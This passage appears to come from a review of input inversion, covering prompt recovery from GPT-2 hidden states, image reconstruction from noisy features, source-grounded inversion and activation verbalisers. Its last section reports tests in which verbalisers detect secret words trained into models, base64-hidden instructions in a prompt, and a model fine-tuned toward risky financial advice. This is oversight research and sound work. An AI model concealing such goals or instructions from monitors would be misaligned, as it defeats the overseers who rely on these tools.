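The recovery algorithm SIPIT needs the hidden states of one layer at every position. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until the model reproduces that state. It then keeps the recovered token and repeats the search for each later position, using gradients to choose which candidates to try first. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials.

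SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. About a tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, which SIPIT could not have guessed from knowledge of language. So, unlike with most image reconstructions, there is no doubt about whether a prior supplied some of the recovered content.

Recovering the prompt is far easier with the states at every position. With only the last state, the same trial and error would involve about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the last state is enough in principle, but leave an efficient method for future work.

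Even with every state available, recovering the text depends on the search method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjust a continuous vector until GPT-2 produces the right state, then look for a nearby token. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly when they tested up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5% with up to 10,000 tokens and twice as many search steps. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

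Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested how much text a trained decoder could recover from a transformer's last state alone. Badger trained a small transformer to predict the next token of educational web pages, froze it, and trained the decoder to reproduce passages of 512 tokens. The decoder recovered 5.0% of the tokens, barely more than the 4.7% recovered from a transformer with random weights. A new decoder recovered 33.5% from a frozen transformer trained as an autoencoder, so a single vector can hold much more decodable information about the passage than the next-token model's last state did.

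Badger concludes that language models retain relatively little of their input, which seems to contradict Nikolaou and colleagues. Badger reconciles the two findings by distinguishing three meanings of "invertible". In the strictest, every possible output vector must belong to exactly one input, and language models fail this test. In the weakest, the inputs in a given collection must all produce different vectors, which practically all models satisfy. Under Badger's own standard, a model is invertible if someone can find a working inverse with limited computation, about 96 hours on one older graphics processor. By that standard, the last state of an ordinary language model retains little of a long passage. Shorter texts can be recovered much better, as Morris and colleagues had shown for prompts.

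A larger decoder or longer training might still recover more. The autoencoder's original decoder had recovered 43.3% of the tokens, compared with 33.5% for the new one, which gives some idea of the possible underestimate.

### Recovery from noisy features

Nikolaou and colleagues also prove that SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest states that different tokens would produce at that position. The guarantee covers only errors this small, but recovery can still work with much larger random errors when many features record the same thing.

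*Readout Representation* measures this by adding random noise to the features of 64 photographs before inverting them. The size of the disturbance is measured by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and noisy features. At a distance of 0.7, the noise has about ten times the variance of the features. The researchers then search for an image that matches the noisy features, using an untrained network as the prior. They count the original as recovered if the pixels of the two images are within a correlation distance of 0.1. The largest disturbance that still allows recovery is the image's "representation size" at that layer.

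The table shows the average sizes for VGG19, along with how many numbers each layer outputs for a 224 × 224 image.

| Features | Numbers in all | Representation size |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| First convolution of group 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| First convolution of group 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| First convolution of group 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| First convolution of group 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
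| First convolution of group 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

The likely explanation is redundancy. If 100 features all record the same brightness and each has independent noise, their average has a tenth of the noise. The first layer has more than 20 numbers for every pixel value, so a search that fits them all at once averages out much of the noise. Across the vision models, layers with more numbers generally had larger representation sizes, though the pattern weakened in the deepest layers.

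The results for other models were mixed. Images could still be recovered despite heavy noise in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, but only in the lower layers of CLIP. Among language models, text could be recovered almost perfectly from the lower layers of BERT and a 350-million-parameter OPT model at distances up to 0.7, while recovery from GPT-2 was much worse. Neither the width of the hidden states nor the size of the vocabulary explained the differences between language models.

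Random noise is a mild test in one respect, because it spreads over all directions in the feature space. An error of the same size concentrated in the few directions that distinguish two images could do far more damage, especially in an ill-conditioned network.

### When the reader supplies the content

Based on these experiments, *Readout Representation* proposes that a feature vector represents whatever a given reading procedure, the readout, recovers from it. The usual view is that it represents the input that caused it. If π is the readout, the features h represent s when π(h) = s. A whole region of feature space, rather than a single point, then represents each image. The definition also covers errors and dreams. If someone looks at a rope and reports a snake, the brain activity represents a snake, even though a rope caused it.

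The definition depends heavily on the reader. If a generator turned weak brain signals into photorealistic giraffes, the definition would count those signals as representing giraffes. The paper requires the network and reader together to identify at least two different inputs correctly, which excludes readers that always give the same answer. But a reader could meet that requirement even if most of its other answers had no basis in the network's activity.

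The researchers report that the findings also held without the untrained network. As another control, they applied the prior to noisy images without any network, which gave the size of 0.32 in the table. The prior alone therefore can't explain the much larger sizes in the first three groups of VGG19. The difference is less convincing for group 4, whose sizes varied widely around 0.40.

Images of random pixels had a representation size of zero at every layer, which the paper relates to how well the network has learned to handle an image. This result may depend more on the reconstruction method than the paper suggests. The first convolution outputs over 3 million numbers, so it is unlikely to lose a random image completely. The search may have failed because its prior fits noise very slowly, as Ulyanov and colleagues had found.

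The choice of reader also determines whether the definition covers use. When the reader is the rest of the network, which turns the features into a class, the definition describes what the network itself extracts. This can differ greatly from what a person can recover from the same features with an outside search.

### Inverses that use the original forward pass

Two methods from 2026 are meant to show what a feature responds to in a particular image, using both the code and the activations from the run that produced it. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, argues that the code alone doesn't determine which computation it came from, because many inputs can share a code. Shu's method, source-grounded inversion, therefore works backwards through the network as it behaved on the original image.

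At each stage, the method estimates the earlier activations from the later ones, h, in two steps:

y₀ = G(Jᵀh / C)

y = y₀ + D(Jᵀ(h − Jy₀))

J is a matrix of the rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones for this image, and C is the number of channels in the later layer. Backpropagation multiplies by the transpose, Jᵀ, but this doesn't undo the layer. If a layer with one channel multiplies its input by 10, an input of 2 becomes 20. Dividing by 10 would recover the 2, but backpropagation multiplies by 10 again and gives 200. G corrects the result, here by dividing by 100. The second step runs the estimate forwards through J, compares the result with h, sends the mismatch back and applies another correction, D. Shu fits G and D by linear regression, typically on about 4,000 images, then reuses them for new ones.

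The new method's reconstructions look far more like the originals than those from a search of the kind Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced. On 16 images and a ResNet-18, their cosine similarity to the original pixels was 0.939, compared with 0.035 for the search. Yet the images from the search matched the target features well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958. The search took 24 seconds per image, while the new method took 0.14 seconds, not counting the initial fitting.

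Shu tested where the resemblance comes from by combining the code of image A with the matrices J from image B. The result had a similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A, so the picture came almost entirely from B's forward pass. A reconstruction's resemblance to the original is therefore no evidence about what the code alone contains. DeconvNet's recorded positions had raised the same problem. Shu acknowledges the problem and doesn't treat similarity to the original as a measure of correctness.

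The code still has some influence. A code of zeros always gives a blank result, and different channels of the same layer give different pictures. In a GPT-2 version of the swap test, the result was also closer to the text that supplied the forward pass (similarity 0.496) than to the text that supplied the code (0.189).

The other method, adjoint inversion, is by the same researcher (Shu, 2026, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*). It backpropagates each channel's activations separately and normalises the signal at several points along the way. Only the scales and offsets for the normalised signals are trained. This produces one picture per channel, and the reconstruction is the sum of these pictures, weighted by how active each channel was.

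On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, these reconstructions scored 41.7 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity with a maximum of 100. The 2015-style decoder scored 15.9 and the 2014-style search 7.5, but the comparison is uneven because neither older method receives the original activations. The ranking also depended on the resolution at which Shu measured similarity. On small CIFAR-100 images enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the decoder scored higher, 0.603 to 0.329 (on a scale up to 1), but it scored lower, 0.275 to 0.444, when Shu shrank the same outputs back to 32 × 32. Results on a vision transformer were much weaker, with a correlation of 0.217 between the reconstruction and the original.

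### Testing use by intervention

Neither a reconstruction nor a swap test shows whether later layers use a feature. Testing that requires changing the feature and seeing whether the network's output changes.

For source-grounded inversion, Shu ranked channels by how much each seemed to support the predicted class, based on its activation and gradient. Replacing the top channels with their average values lowered the network's preference for that class more than replacing random channels did, in all 48 combinations of three networks, four depths and four group sizes. The experiment shows that these channels affect the prediction, but it doesn't test whether their pictures show what they contribute, because the ranking didn't use the pictures.

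The Birman cat experiment with adjoint inversion tests the pictures more directly. Shu took one photograph of a Birman and ranked the channels by how much of each channel's picture fell on the cat's tail. Shu then used this ranking to order the removal of channels for all the Birman test photographs. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the highest-ranked channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random and 0.88 when the highest-ranked channels were removed last. The pictures therefore helped to identify channels that matter for the classification, although the experiment covered only one breed and the ranking used only one region of one photograph.

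The clearest case of recoverable information that a network does not use comes from the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Its classifier reads only one extra token, which gathers information from the image patches. Shu set each patch token to zero in turn, at four depths and on 128 photographs. At the last of these depths, this had no effect on the prediction, because no later layer passes information from the patches to the extra token. The classifier therefore uses nothing the patch tokens contain at that point, yet source-grounded inversion still produced pictures from them.

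### Descriptions of activations in words

The same distinction applies to systems that describe a language model's activations in ordinary language. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the target model and answers questions about them. People hope to learn from these answers what the target model knows or intends, but the verbaliser could instead recover the prompt from the activations and answer from its own knowledge. Its answers would then reveal nothing that a reader of the prompt couldn't work out.

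Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this explanation with questions about facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbaliser trained to read activations from Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the ordinary Llama model when given only the text of the prompt. These questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser gets anything from the activations beyond the prompt.

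They then checked whether the activations contain enough of the prompt for this explanation to work. They trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, and gave only the recovered text to the ordinary model. The average was again 64%. The model did worse than the verbaliser on athletes' positions and sports but better on the countries that foods come from. The verbaliser could therefore work by recovering the prompt, though the equal averages don't prove that it does.

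Li and colleagues also gave the verbaliser facts that the target model lacked. The verbaliser often used these facts in its answers, as if they had come from the target model. Image decoders had filled in typical colours in the same way.

One reply is to test the verbaliser on information that is neither in the prompt nor in its own knowledge. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million examples. Part of this training was itself a form of inversion, in which the verbaliser predicted the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. They then tested a verbaliser on 20 versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser had been trained on activations only from the original Gemma, and the test prompts didn't contain the secret word.

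It named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. The secret was only in the altered model's weights, so recovering the prompt can't explain these answers. The success rate is low, but the test shows that activations can reveal more than the input text.

Another of their tests is less conclusive. A Llama model received a prompt containing hidden instructions written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The verbaliser identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. However, it could have done this by recovering the encoded text from the activations and decoding it itself.

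Karvonen and colleagues also ran the original and the altered version of a model on the same prompt and gave the verbaliser only the difference between their activations. Subtraction removes much of what the two runs share, including information about the prompt. The verbaliser could still detect that one model had been trained to give risky financial advice, even though the prompt was unrelated to money.

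Later work suggests that the objection still applies to many evaluations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that input recovery makes these verbalisers hard to evaluate, and that the verbalisers' answers are often vague or invented. Changing the training made them easier to use but only slightly more capable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce invented content with an inverter that writes text without seeing a question, so the wording of a question can't suggest an answer.

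Checking a description against the activation doesn't fully solve the problem. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) discusses natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards keeping the rebuilt activation close to the original. But the prompt determines the activation, so a description that just repeated the prompt could do very well. False details can also survive if they hardly affect the rebuilt activation. The paper reports that these descriptions contain false statements about the input, which don't become less frequent with further training.

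A verbaliser can also miss information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether a verbaliser can put it into words, and describes verbalisers that miss particular concepts. A verbaliser's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the target model doesn't represent it.

Correct answers from the verbaliser also don't show whether a model uses the information in the activations that the verbaliser read. The models with a secret word must use it somewhere, since their hints depend on it, but they may not use those particular activations. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the hints change too.
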